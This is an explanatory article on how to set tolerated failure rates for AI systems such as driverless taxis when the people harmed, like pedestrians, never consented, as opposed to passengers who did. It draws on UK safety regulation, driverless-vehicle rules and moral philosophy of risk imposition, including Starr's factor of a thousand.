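# Tolerated failure rates for AI when the people harmed did not consent

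## What a tolerated failure rate is and who bears the failures

A driverless taxi can injure its passenger, who ordered the ride and could have taken a bus, or a pedestrian who was only crossing the road. A *tolerated failure rate* is the highest frequency of harmful failures, per mile, per use or per year, at which an operator may still deploy a system. The question is whether the same rate should apply to both people or whether the pedestrian has a claim to a lower one, and if so, how much lower and why. The same question arises for any AI system that can harm people who never used it. *Users* are people who chose to use a system and could have declined. *Bystanders* are people exposed to its failures without having chosen to use it; safety rules often call them third parties or uninvolved persons.

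A car that moves cannot have a failure rate of zero. Engineers usually define safety as freedom from unreasonable risk, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that developers of automated vehicles have to trade some safety for mobility in a practically open world. Regulation that assumes safety means no risk leaves those developers unsure of their legal position, or in the worst case keeps the technology off the road. Someone therefore has to choose a tolerated failure rate, or a procedure to use in place of one.

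### Risk to one person and risk to many

Much of the vocabulary comes from British nuclear regulation. In 1986, a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it thought tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and extended the framework to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The framework is still in force. In June 2025, HSE announced that it was moving the text to web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

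*Individual risk* is the yearly probability that a given hazard kills one specified person. The figure depends heavily on which person is specified. HSE remarked in 1988 that a national average risk of dying while hang-gliding is meaningless, because what matters is the risk to people who hang-glide. Likewise, a national average for taxi deaths hides the exposure of people who live on the streets where the taxis run. Assessors therefore use a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. HSE usually constructs a separate hypothetical person for each exposed population, so the method already allows different limits for a passenger and a pedestrian. It also prevents an employer from repeatedly replacing workers and then claiming that each one's exposure was short.

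*Societal risk* is the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people at once. A hundred taxi deaths spread over a year and a hundred on one evening after a faulty software update could pose the same individual risk to everyone in the city. People take the single event far more seriously, partly because it raises questions of responsibility and public accountability that scattered accidents do not.

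The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three regions. The top region is *unacceptable*, and the regulator rules out activities there whatever their benefits, except for exceptional reasons. The bottom region is *broadly acceptable* and contains risks comparable to those people regard as trivial in daily life. The region between them is *tolerable*. People put up with these risks for the sake of a benefit, on condition that the operator has assessed them properly, keeps them under review and has made them as low as reasonably practicable. In law, "as low as reasonably practicable" means that the operator must pay for a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

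These boundaries are directly relevant to the taxi. HSE's ceiling for members of the public is a tenth of its ceiling for workers (1 in 10,000 a year against 1 in 1,000), but the floor of the tolerable region is one in a million for both. So whether a person took a job or merely lives nearby affects when HSE forbids a risk, but not when it treats the risk as broadly acceptable.

### From a personal limit to a rate per mile

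A limit on individual risk protects a person, whereas an operator needs a limit on the system. The conversion takes two steps:

permitted deaths per year = individual limit × number of people equally exposed

permitted failure rate = permitted deaths per year ÷ miles (or uses) per year

Suppose that 500,000 people in a city are equally exposed to the taxis as pedestrians, and that the limit for each is one in a million a year. The fleet may then kill one pedestrian every two years. If it drives 50 million miles a year, the permitted rate is one pedestrian death per 100 million miles. (The rate counts fatal failures. If only one failure in a thousand kills, the permitted rate for failures of every severity is a thousand times higher.)

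If the fleet doubles while the number of pedestrians in the city stays the same, the permitted number of pedestrian deaths also stays the same, so the permitted rate per mile halves. The permitted rate for passengers hardly changes, because twice the miles normally means about twice the riders. The gap between the two rates per mile therefore depends on the size of the fleet, even if the limits on individual risk for pedestrians and passengers never change.

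In *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019) calculated separate limits for users and passers-by on German motorways. The limit for users was the existing motorway risk plus a small allowance for new technology, which came to 2.15 deaths per billion kilometres at any fleet size. The limit for passers-by was a yearly risk of death of one in four million, so the permitted rate per kilometre fell as automated cars became more common. At about 1.6 million automated cars, the limit for passers-by became the stricter one.

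The yearly limit for the car's user covers every fatal accident in the car, while the limit for a passer-by covers only the new risks that automation brings. Dividing the first by the second gives about 34, but because the limits measure different things, this is not a *voluntary-to-involuntary ratio*, which is the risk tolerated for people who consent divided by the risk tolerated for people who do not.

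The formula can permit a very high death rate per mile when a fleet is small. A pilot fleet that drives only a million miles a year in the same city could kill a pedestrian every two million miles and still stay within the personal limit, although that is dozens of times worse than ordinary human driving. The formula also assumes that all residents are equally exposed, which is a simplification. If a crossing guard outside the taxi depot meets ten times as many taxis as the average resident, keeping the guard's risk within the limit means cutting the permitted deaths for the whole city to a tenth.

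The conversion can also run backwards, from expected failures to a rate. *Risk Management Core* (2023) imagines 1,000 automated vans in Berlin, each operating 22 hours a day. It assumes that each van has three near misses with pedestrians at crosswalks a year, and that one near miss in 3,000 is fatal. That makes one death a year over roughly eight million operating hours. The analysis then compares this rate with human driving in the same city. The result is only as reliable as the assumed near-miss figures.

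### How passengers and pedestrians differ

Consent matters morally because a person who agreed to a risk seems to have less reason to complain if the harm occurs. Besides consent, passengers and pedestrians usually differ in how much they benefit, how much control they have over the danger, and what they know about it.

The passenger benefits by getting a ride. The pedestrian is more like the people below a dam in HSE's example, who carry the risk while others further away share the gains. Pedestrians do benefit if the taxi replaces a worse human driver, but Junietz and colleagues expect non-users to recognize this only when the difference in accident statistics is undeniable.

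At the moment of failure, the person who consented to the risk may well have less control than the person who did not. A passenger in a driverless taxi can cancel the trip or refuse to ride in snow, but can do very little once the taxi is moving, while an alert pedestrian may still be able to step back onto the kerb. The passenger can, however, look up the operator's crash record before booking, while the pedestrian may not even know that the approaching car has no driver.

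The four usually occur together, so evidence that people tolerate less "involuntary" risk often doesn't show whether they were reacting to the missing consent or to one of the other three. Cases where only some of the four are present are therefore useful.

A hospital patient may have signed a consent form for treatment without learning that software would read the scan. The patient may benefit a great deal from the software but has no control over it and cannot choose another hospital in an emergency. A worker whose employer requires the use of an AI tool knows about it and is paid, but can refuse only by risking the job. Junietz and colleagues place job-related risk between voluntary and involuntary risk. A child in the back of the taxi gets the same ride as the parent but had no say in choosing it.

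Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, described two neighbours. A middle-aged worker lives by the gate of a chemical plant because the housing is cheap and the commute short. A child lives there because the parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. Both might face the same individual risk, and a single limit at the plant boundary treats them alike even though the child did not choose to live there.

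A pedestrian who sometimes rides in an automated taxi has shown that the service is worth something to them, and has agreed to the risk of riding. It does not follow that they have agreed to the risk of being hit by one while walking, which they would face even if they had never ridden. This problem persists as automated cars spread. Junietz and colleagues note that no non-users remain at full market share, but this holds only on motorways and not on city streets, where there are still pedestrians. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* therefore divides other road users into subgroups by how they take part in traffic.

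*Involuntary exposure* is exposure to a risk that one did not agree to and cannot reasonably avoid. It is best understood as a matter of degree, because people can agree to a risk more or less fully and can find it more or less difficult to avoid.

### Three kinds of standard

A regulator who wants to protect bystanders more strictly can set an absolute limit on the risk to them, compare the AI's performance with that of humans, or give harm to bystanders more weight in a cost-benefit analysis. The same self-driving taxi can be acceptable under one of these methods and unacceptable under another.

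An absolute limit is a fixed number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion flight hours. The rule limits how often failures happen, so the same figure covers passengers and people on the ground. HSE's ceilings instead limit the risk to an individual. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) proposes setting an absolute limit for each manoeuvre a car makes, arguing that speed limits already fix a maximum risk implicitly.

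A relative limit is based on the failure rate of whatever the system replaces. Most rules for self-driving cars now take this form. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The British government proposed much the same standard in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It considered a numerical target but left it out because early deployments would be too small to yield statistically significant results, safety varies between types of road, and collision figures arrive too late to inform an authorisation.

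Total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. In a hypothetical city, traffic kills 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians a year. After automated cars replace human drivers, it kills 25 people in cars and 55 pedestrians. Total deaths have fallen by a fifth, so the cars pass a test of overall safety, but 15 more pedestrians die each year. The British draft addresses this with a principle that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", though it gives no figure for what counts as disproportionate.

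The remaining option is to weight some harms more heavily than others. Cost-benefit analysis prices a death at the *value of a statistical life*, the total people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. An analyst could count a bystander's death as three users' deaths. A fleet that saved ten passengers a year but killed three additional pedestrians would then narrowly pass, because the three deaths would count as nine. With a weight of four, they would count as twelve and the fleet would fail. HSE suggested a similar weighting in 1988, when it proposed that the price put on lives lost in a major accident should reflect society's extra aversion to many deaths at once. However, weighting doesn't cap the risk to any one person, so a pedestrian at the busiest corner could face almost any danger if enough passengers benefited elsewhere.

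Fischhoff objected to summed analyses on this ground. They typically require only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they actually do. He proposed instead that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society, where the benefits may include a reduction in other risks. On that test, the taxi must make the pedestrian safer overall, or the pedestrian must be compensated in some other way. This protects bystanders very well, but a single resident with nothing to gain could in principle make an entire fleet unacceptable. Fischhoff himself allowed for compromises to make the principle practicable.

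Regulators often combine the methods. In *constrained cost-benefit analysis*, they first require individual risk to be below a fixed limit whatever the cost, then require further reductions only where the benefits exceed the costs. HSE's three regions are somewhat stricter because the gross disproportion test can require further reductions even when the costs exceed the benefits.

### Accepted and acceptable

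The claim that people accept a risk is about what they do or say, so accident records and past behaviour (*revealed preference*) or surveys (*expressed preference*) can support it. Showing that the risk is acceptable, meaning that people may fairly have to bear it, takes a further argument.

Fischhoff urged caution in inferring acceptable risk from people's choices, partly because people choose whole courses of action, and risk is only one part of each. The same driver may overtake a slow car to save time and, on another night, delay the trip home until well after the bars have closed to avoid drunk drivers. Neither choice shows what level of risk the driver finds acceptable in general. Someone with no decent alternative will "accept" a lot of risk.

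Junietz and colleagues warn that the public may also reject a failure rate that is acceptable on every calculation, especially if a fatal crash happens in the first days of service. When HSE calls a risk tolerable, it means that society as a whole is willing to live with it for certain benefits. HSE says expressly that this does not imply everyone would agree to take the risk or have it imposed on them, so a pedestrian may reject a risk that the regulator has correctly classed as tolerable.

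## The moral arguments over consent and imposed risk

A stricter limit on the risk to pedestrians than to passengers is justified only if pedestrians have an objection to the risk that passengers don't. Philosophers and legal theorists have suggested that pedestrians never agreed to the risk, that they get too little in return for it, and that nobody could justify it to them individually. The main counterargument is that a pedestrian's death is no worse than a passenger's.

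### Consent as a waiver

The argument from consent runs as follows.

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to a risk of serious harm.
2. Valid consent waives this right.
3. The passenger has validly consented to the operator's imposing a risk of a crash, and the pedestrian has not.
4. Therefore the operator may impose a risk on the passenger that it may not impose on the pedestrian.

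The right in the first premise is a right against risk, not harm, and it is usually supported with a case in which nobody gets hurt. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) imagines that A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeping B and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. Still, anyone present could permissibly have used force to stop A, the state could legitimately punish A, and no amount of enjoyment for A would justify the act. Smith treats these as signs that A infringed a right of B's. Since B suffered no harm, the obvious candidate is a right against the risk itself.

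According to Doody's *Chance, consent, and COVID-19*, a right against being put at risk gives other people a duty not to infringe it, allows the holder or the state to enforce it, and requires anyone who infringes it to pay compensation. Weightier considerations can override the duty, but compensation may still be owed. So a city might be justified in allowing driverless taxis even though each pedestrian has a right against the risk and a claim to compensation after a crash.

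A pedestrian who knows that there are cars about may still not have consented to the risk they pose. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a similar case in her essay "Imposing Risks", which Doody quotes. A tired traveller takes a quicker route home from the station through a badly lit warehouse district, knowing that muggers sometimes work there, and is mugged. The traveller has a complaint despite knowingly taking the chance, whereas someone who buys a ticket in an honest lottery and loses does not. Thomson suggests that the traveller never consented to any particular person's imposing the risk, while the ticket-buyer dealt with whoever runs the lottery.

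Doody doubts that this explains the difference. A poker player who loses everything to a stranger who joined late has no complaint either, even though the player never agreed to anything with that stranger. Doody suggests instead that the player also put the stranger's money at risk, while the traveller put the mugger at no comparable risk. On either explanation, pedestrians are in the traveller's position, because they make no agreement with the taxi company and pose almost no danger to the people in its cars.

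The passenger did make an agreement, but it counts as valid consent only if the passenger was competent, adequately informed and acting voluntarily. Doody imagines two people in a bar during the pandemic. Missy has absorbed so much misinformation that she badly underestimates the danger. Essie works there and would stay away if she could afford to. Both came in by choice, but it isn't clear that either waived her right. Taxi passengers will include people like them, such as a rider who believes that driverless cars don't crash or a cleaner whose shift ends after the last bus.

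Terms of service make the information condition harder to meet, since a customer can accept them without reading a line. Still, reading them is not quite the right test. A passenger who skips the terms but knows roughly how often such taxis crash has understood the risk that matters, and one who reads forty pages of liability disclaimers may not have. Skipping the terms does matter if the operator mentions an unusual danger only there, such as a known weakness in heavy rain. (American rules for commercial spaceflight, by contrast, require operators to describe the dangers to passengers in writing.)

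The risk of a new system may be unknown, even to its operator. An operator whose cars have driven five million miles without a death cannot tell whether the true rate is one death per 10 million miles or one per 500 million. Its passengers can agree to ride despite that uncertainty, but not to a particular rate. If the operator knows more than it tells them, they haven't properly agreed to the uncertainty either.

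Poor consent is a reason to lower the limit for passengers towards the limit for pedestrians, not to raise the pedestrian limit. The voluntary-to-involuntary ratio should therefore be smaller for a service whose users hardly know what they are accepting. Even with perfect consent, a passenger's risk could affect other people. Doody points out that drinkers who willingly risk infection may fill hospital beds that other people need. Passengers who willingly risk a crash may do the same.

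### The paralysis problem

The first premise of the consent argument is much too strong as it stands. Doody argues that nearly every action imposes some risk on someone. If everyone has a right against any imposed risk, and it is wrong to do what another person has a right that you not do, then almost nothing is permissible except perhaps sitting silently and motionlessly at home. A driver would need the agreement of every pedestrian along the route, and any one of them could prevent the trip by refusing. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* similarly warns that strict ownership of one's body threatens to rule out any fire without the unanimous consent of everyone it might affect.

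In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defended strong natural rights, a position that might be expected to favor the pedestrian. He asked why we should not prohibit every act that crosses another person's boundaries without prior consent, and answered that finding the victim and asking may be impossible or ruinously expensive. A taxi operator is in this position because it can be fairly sure that its cars will eventually hit someone but does not know whom.

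Nozick then asked how small a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. One could multiply the probability by the severity of the harm and call the act a violation when the product reaches a fixed threshold. The natural threshold is the smallest harm that would violate a person's rights if it were certain. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, a penny corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of death, which is a thousand times stricter than a limit of one in a million. The threshold could be even lower, because the tradition also counts stealing a pin as a violation, and a pin may be worth less than a penny. Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled way to draw the line. He added that perhaps one should not start from probabilities, because almost any cutoff between zero and one will then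 look arbitrary, but he knew of no satisfactory theory that started elsewhere.

### Ways out

Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to preserve a right against having risks imposed on us while still allowing ordinary life. The first limits the right to risks above a threshold. The second allows good enough reasons to override the right, with a duty to compensate whenever they do.

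A risk threshold, which has the same form as HSE's ceilings, would permit making toast and forbid Russian roulette. Smith's first objection is that it would also permit some versions of roulette. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and A chooses at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet. The risk to B is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet firing at B still seems to violate B's rights.

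Smith's other objection, which comes from McCarthy, matters more for taxis. Suppose a factory owner can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond shared with one neighbour, who then faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, who then face a one-in-a-million chance each. If the threshold for infringing a right lies between those figures, dumping in the pond infringes the neighbour's right, while dumping in the river infringes no one's, even though it has about a 64 per cent chance of harming at least one person. A driverless fleet also spreads a small risk over many people. If the limit were one in a million a year, a city of ten million could lose ten residents annually without anyone's risk exceeding it. A threshold for each bystander therefore needs a second limit on total deaths.

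McCarthy argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that sufficiently strong reasons can make the infringement permissible, just as a person who suddenly falls ill may take a stranger's medicine to survive. Critics say this devalues rights. Smith objects that making toast imposes a minute risk of fire on the neighbours, and that a right that yields to someone's wish for toast can't be worth much. On McCarthy's view, the pedestrian has a right against being put at risk by even the safest taxi, but how much protection it gives depends entirely on how strong the reasons for imposing the risk are.

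Smith and Doody challenge the idea that roulette is worse than driving because roulette players intend to impose a risk and drivers don't. In Smith's case, A's toaster is broken and someone offers A a slice of toast for playing low-risk roulette on B. A wants only the toast, but playing for that reason is hardly better. Doody adds the case of a man who fires his pistol in the air for fun and does not care who is nearby. A rule about intentions would also give pedestrians no claim against even a grossly negligent taxi company, since the company never aims to hit anyone.

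Compensation is a neater way to avoid banning every risky act. Nozick distinguished between paying only the people a risky act harms and paying everyone who faces the risk. He thought the second might be fairer but enormously cumbersome, and he showed how people could convert the first into something like it. Suppose an operator must pay $10 million to the estate of each pedestrian it kills. A resident with a one-in-a-million chance of being killed each year could sell the right to that payment in advance, though for no more than $10 a year. The resident would benefit while alive, but the eventual victim would still not be fully compensated. Nozick also argued that payment does not make every act permissible, because some acts frighten even the people they never harm. Someone told "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000" will spend the month afraid even if their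 arm is never broken. Operators who must pay for deaths have a reason to prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate. This lowers the failure rate but doesn't guarantee pedestrians any particular limit on it.

A city could also put the limit to a vote. Nozick remarked that a society might allow mining and trains but forbid a form of roulette no more dangerous to the passer-by, because it judges the first two valuable enough. Some institution has to make that judgement, and an elected one has a better claim to do so than a taxi company. But a vote does not waive the rights of those who lose it. If 60 per cent of residents ride in the taxis and 40 per cent only walk, the riders can vote through any level of risk to pedestrians. Children and visitors have no vote, and no city's electorate can consent for people elsewhere, which matters for AI systems whose failures cross borders.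 A vote can settle who chooses the limit, and it may well produce a number, but it doesn't show that the number is fair to the people outvoted.

Nozick credits Charles Fried with the idea that everyone would agree to exchange risks through a pool, in which each person may impose normal risks of death on the others and accepts the same from them. Everyone gains the freedom to drive, build and light stoves. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk has received nothing comparable to what the drivers received. The objection mostly stands even though the drivers were once children and children who survive will get to drive. People who walk everywhere also bear the risks of driving without a comparable benefit, and they do so all their lives.

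### Fairness

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, makes exchange part of the right not to be exposed to risk.

1. Everyone has a prima facie right that others not expose them to risk.
2. An equitable social system of risk-taking can override that right, but only if the system works to the advantage of the exposed person.
3. The taxis benefit passengers by giving them rides. They benefit a pedestrian who never rides only by making the streets safer or in some other indirect way.
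4. Therefore a failure rate that is permissible for passengers may be impermissible for pedestrians.

This avoids paralysis, because nobody has to ask permission, and it gives a starting point for setting a limit on the risk to pedestrians. Suppose that human drivers give each resident a yearly chance of ten in a million of dying as a pedestrian, and that replacing them with driverless taxis would raise it to twelve in a million. Regular riders may gain enough from cheap transport to outweigh the added risk. Residents who never ride and don't benefit in some other way would be worse off, so their risk has to stay at or below ten in a million.

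Fischhoff requires that everyone gain on balance from each technology separately, whereas Hansson requires only that they gain from a system of risk-taking. That system could include ambulances, deliveries and much else that helps people who never take a driverless taxi. This is the weak point in Hansson's argument, because almost any single risk will pass if the system is broad enough. A regulator who wants the argument to protect pedestrians has to judge the taxis more or less on their own.

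Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, used accident law to develop a different account of fairness. He argued that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from *non-reciprocal* risks, which are greater than and different in kind from the risks the victims impose in return. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so a pilot who causes a collision is liable only if negligent. People on the ground don't endanger the aircraft above them, so the pilot is liable for ground damage even without negligence. Fletcher applied the same reasoning to the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. He argued that the result would have been different in textile country, where there were many mills and reservoirs and each owner would have threatened the others with flooding.

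Drivers impose similar risks on one another, so the risk of ordinary driving is reciprocal among them. A pedestrian poses little danger to people in a two-tonne car, so the taxi's risk to pedestrians is non-reciprocal. Its risk to passengers is also non-reciprocal, because they pose no comparable danger to the company. Reciprocity therefore doesn't distinguish passengers from pedestrians without the further fact that passengers agreed to the ride.

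Fletcher held that each person has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else, but that the remedy for a breach is payment, not an injunction or a criminal penalty. He wrote that "the interests of society may often require a disproportionate distribution of risk". He also allowed excuses. In one American case, blasting frightened mother mink on a farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court found that nobody could have anticipated it. Fletcher read this as an excuse of unavoidable ignorance, which releases the defendant from paying but leaves the victim's right intact. A pedestrian injured by a software fault that nobody could have foreseen might then have no claim against the operator but a priority claim on a public insurance scheme.

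Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's reciprocity test and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. These distinguish passengers from pedestrians better than reciprocity does. A passenger could have taken the bus and benefits from the ride, while a pedestrian has to cross the road somewhere and may get no benefit. The same considerations also explain why a pedestrian who runs out against a red light has a weaker claim. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, likewise urges tort lawyers to attend more to how fairly the burdens and benefits of risky activities are shared. Both are about who should pay after an accident, so applying them to how many accidents a regulator should allow takes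 a further step.

### Prospects and outcomes

Hypothetical consent is another proposed way to avoid paralysis. The argument is that the pedestrian never agreed to the taxis but would have agreed if asked. An agreement that someone would have made does not bind them as an actual one does, so it is not literally a waiver. The argument is better understood as the claim that refusing would be unreasonable. T. M. Scanlon based a moral theory, *contractualism*, on that idea. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that, under this theory, right actions are those that one could justify to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Each person is owed a separate justification, so contractualists compare one person's objection with another's and don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one large harm.

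By this argument, the taxi's failure rate is permissible only if nobody has a reasonable objection to it, and a pedestrian may have one where a passenger doesn't. In a city of 500,000 where taxis kill one pedestrian every two years, for example, whether a pedestrian has a reasonable objection depends on when we compare the objections.

The *ex post* view judges by what actually happened, so whoever dies has the strongest objection. No single rider's convenience compares with a life, so the view rules out the taxis. It also rules out ordinary driving and most other useful activities that occasionally kill someone, which brings back the paralysis problem. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as tenable despite this problem.

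Ex post contractualism is easy to confuse with a cruder view that the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* calls actualism. Suppose an engineer leaves a bridge unreinforced although there is an even chance that it will collapse under a heavy load, and it holds. For an actualist, the engineer did the right thing because the bridge held, but nobody can use that test when deciding what to do. Ex post contractualists can foresee that somebody will die and consider that person's objection before deciding.

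If a policy is judged by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*), each pedestrian can object only to a one-in-a-million yearly risk, and that objection is far easier to answer. Johann Frick is a leading defender of this approach. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines it as acting on principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where each person's claim depends on the policy's expected value to them.

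It is tempting to think that this favours the bystander, who takes the risk and gets no ride. The numbers suggest otherwise. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10 a year to the pedestrian. A keen rider who gains $200 a year on balance has a much stronger claim. The pedestrian's claim only catches up at a yearly risk of one in 50,000, which is twenty times higher. So the ex ante view does set a limit for bystanders, but it is a loose one, and it gets looser the more some rider enjoys the service. (A contractualist could refuse to measure claims in money, but would then need some other way to compare a small risk of death with a cheap ride.)

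Ex ante views also make people's claims depend on what the operator knows. Suppose the operator discovers that its cars fail to detect one rare model of wheelchair, and that only one resident uses it. The expected number of deaths hasn't changed, but nearly all the risk now falls on one known person, whose claim is overwhelming. Suikkanen objects that ex ante views treat irrelevant information about personal identity as morally significant. In practice, a company could also keep everyone's claims small by not investigating whom its AI system fails to detect. A regulator who uses the ex ante view should therefore require the operator to investigate this.

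*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists over whether to count actual or expected outcomes. If they count actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks in most public policy. If they count only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, sees some middle ground, because it can be reasonable to accept exposure to a risk of harm that nobody could acceptably inflict directly, but finds it hard to define "directly" without relying on the agent's intentions. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. That seems right for the pedestrian, who can object to the risk before any crash and has a much stronger complaint after one, but it leaves open how to weigh harms against risks.

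A theory must also consider outcomes to explain compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot show why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive a reasonable payment. On that view, if a risk was justifiable to everyone beforehand, the fact that someone is later harmed makes no difference.

### The case for equal limits

The arguments so far give pedestrians and passengers different claims. The case against different limits starts from what the two have in common.

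1. A pedestrian's death is as bad as a passenger's.
2. Money and engineering time for safety are limited.
3. A stricter limit for pedestrians will sometimes direct those resources to where they save fewer lives.
4. Therefore a regulator should apply one standard to both groups and save as many people as possible.

If a regulator has $60 million to spend, better passenger protection at $5 million per life saved would save twelve passengers, while better pedestrian detection at $15 million per life saved would save four pedestrians. A regulator who chooses pedestrian detection owes the twelve passengers an explanation.

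Sunstein (1997), in *Bad Deaths*, presents evidence that people will pay a premium to avoid deaths they find especially dreadful, uncontrollable, involuntary or unfairly distributed. He thinks some of these judgements rest on selective attention and confusion. He argues that hardly any risk is wholly involuntary, and that the useful question is how difficult or expensive it would be to avoid. That is a good objection to a sharp line between voluntary and involuntary risk, but the risk from a taxi is still harder to avoid for pedestrians, who would have to stay off the streets, than for passengers, who could accept a slower journey. Sunstein would still give special attention to deaths that place heavy burdens on others, involve unusual suffering or have unjust distributional effects. Deaths caused by a fleet whose crashes were concentrated in poor districts where few people could afford to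 ride might qualify on the last ground.

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, shows that cost-benefit analysis can conflict with saving the most lives, although economists who favour counting lives sometimes appeal to it. If 1,000 people each face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the expected toll is one death whether the chances are independent or a single event kills either everyone or nobody. If people care only about their odds of survival, both risks deserve the same spending. But cost-benefit analysis measures welfare by people's own preferences, and they may prefer risks over which they have some individual control to a single draw for the whole group. An analyst who overrules that preference to save more lives is no longer doing cost-benefit analysis, and needs a moral argument for the lives-saved rule. By the same reasoning, cost-benefit analysis must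 count any dislike people have of involuntary risk. A critical review of Sunstein's later book *Risk and Reason* objects more broadly to turning ethical questions into a search for the cheapest way to save lives.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks. A company can pay for pedestrian detection by raising fares, without reducing passenger protection. And two deaths can be equally bad even if only one of the victims had a claim against the company that caused both.

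The equal-value argument is stronger when a strict limit delays a safer system. Suppose human drivers kill 40 pedestrians a year in a city, and the driverless taxis that could replace them would kill 20. If the regulator allows no more than five deaths a year, and the company needs two more years to meet that limit, 40 more pedestrians will die than if the taxis had been allowed immediately. That makes the limit hard to defend as a way to protect pedestrians.

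### What kind of limit follows

Hansson's fairness argument gives the best support for a stricter bystander limit. It also suggests that the limit should start at the risk bystanders would face without the system. If they get nothing else from the taxis, their risk should not rise above that level. A passenger can reasonably accept more risk in exchange for a ride, and this consent explains why an operator may exceed the starting point for passengers but not for bystanders. How far the operator may exceed it depends on what the passenger understands and wants, so the two arguments together support a higher limit for passengers but do not determine the ratio between the two limits.

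Fletcher's principle supports compensation whatever limit the regulator chooses, and a vote gives the regulator authority to choose one. Neither requires a stricter limit for bystanders. Contractualism might, but in its ex ante form the limit depends on the monetary value placed on a life and how enthusiastic the riders are, and in its ex post form it is hard to justify any limit above zero. The equal-value argument is a reason against a limit so strict that it keeps a more dangerous alternative on the road, but it does not rule out every stricter limit.

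None of these arguments establishes how many times more risk a user may bear than a bystander. That figure has to come from the risks people actually accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr looked at those risks in 1969 and arrived at a factor of about a thousand.

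## Starr's factor of a thousand and the surveys that tested it

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr argued that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its social costs by trial, error and later correction. He assumed that the risks Americans were already running were roughly the ones they were prepared to run, rather than asking them which risks they would accept. If he was right, an analyst can work out a tolerated failure rate from accident records and economic statistics. This is called the revealed preference method.

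The 1969 paper rests on two assumptions, which Otway and Cohen (1975) quote in *Revealed Preferences*. The first is that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns. The second is that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept later.

### How Starr arrived at a thousand

Starr measured the risk of an activity in deaths per hour of exposure and its benefit in dollars per person per year. He took the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as skiing, to be what the average participant spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one to be what it added to a person's income. For example, he estimated that without electricity, annual national product per head would fall by about $1,000, or almost a quarter.

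He then plotted the activities on a graph, with benefit along the bottom and risk up the side, and drew one curve for the voluntary activities and another for the involuntary ones. Both seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit:

accepted risk = *k* × benefit³

Doubling the benefit therefore multiplies the accepted risk by eight. The constant *k* is larger for voluntary activities, but both curves raise the benefit to the same power, so the ratio between them is the same at every level of benefit. On Starr's graph the curves were about three orders of magnitude apart, so he concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

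Starr's factor of 1,000 applies to activities with the same benefit. A passenger normally benefits much more from a driverless taxi than a pedestrian does, so the cube law would lower the pedestrian's limit a second time. If the pedestrian gets a tenth of the passenger's benefit, the accepted risk falls by another factor of 1,000, for a total factor of a million. If the pedestrian gets no benefit, the accepted risk is zero. A limit of zero would forbid ordinary traffic as well as taxis, so the formula can hardly be used to divide risk between the users and bystanders of one technology.

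Starr's factor of a thousand compares risks per hour of exposure, and the ratio between yearly risks can be much smaller. A skier may spend 50 hours a year on the slopes, while someone who lives beside a power station may be there for most of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the skier accepts 1,000 times the neighbour's risk per hour, the skier's risk per year is only about six times the neighbour's (1,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760). A taxi passenger and a pedestrian may spend similar amounts of time near the taxis, in which case the hourly and yearly ratios would be close. But a regulator needs to know how many hours each group spends at risk before applying the factor to yearly limits such as HSE's.

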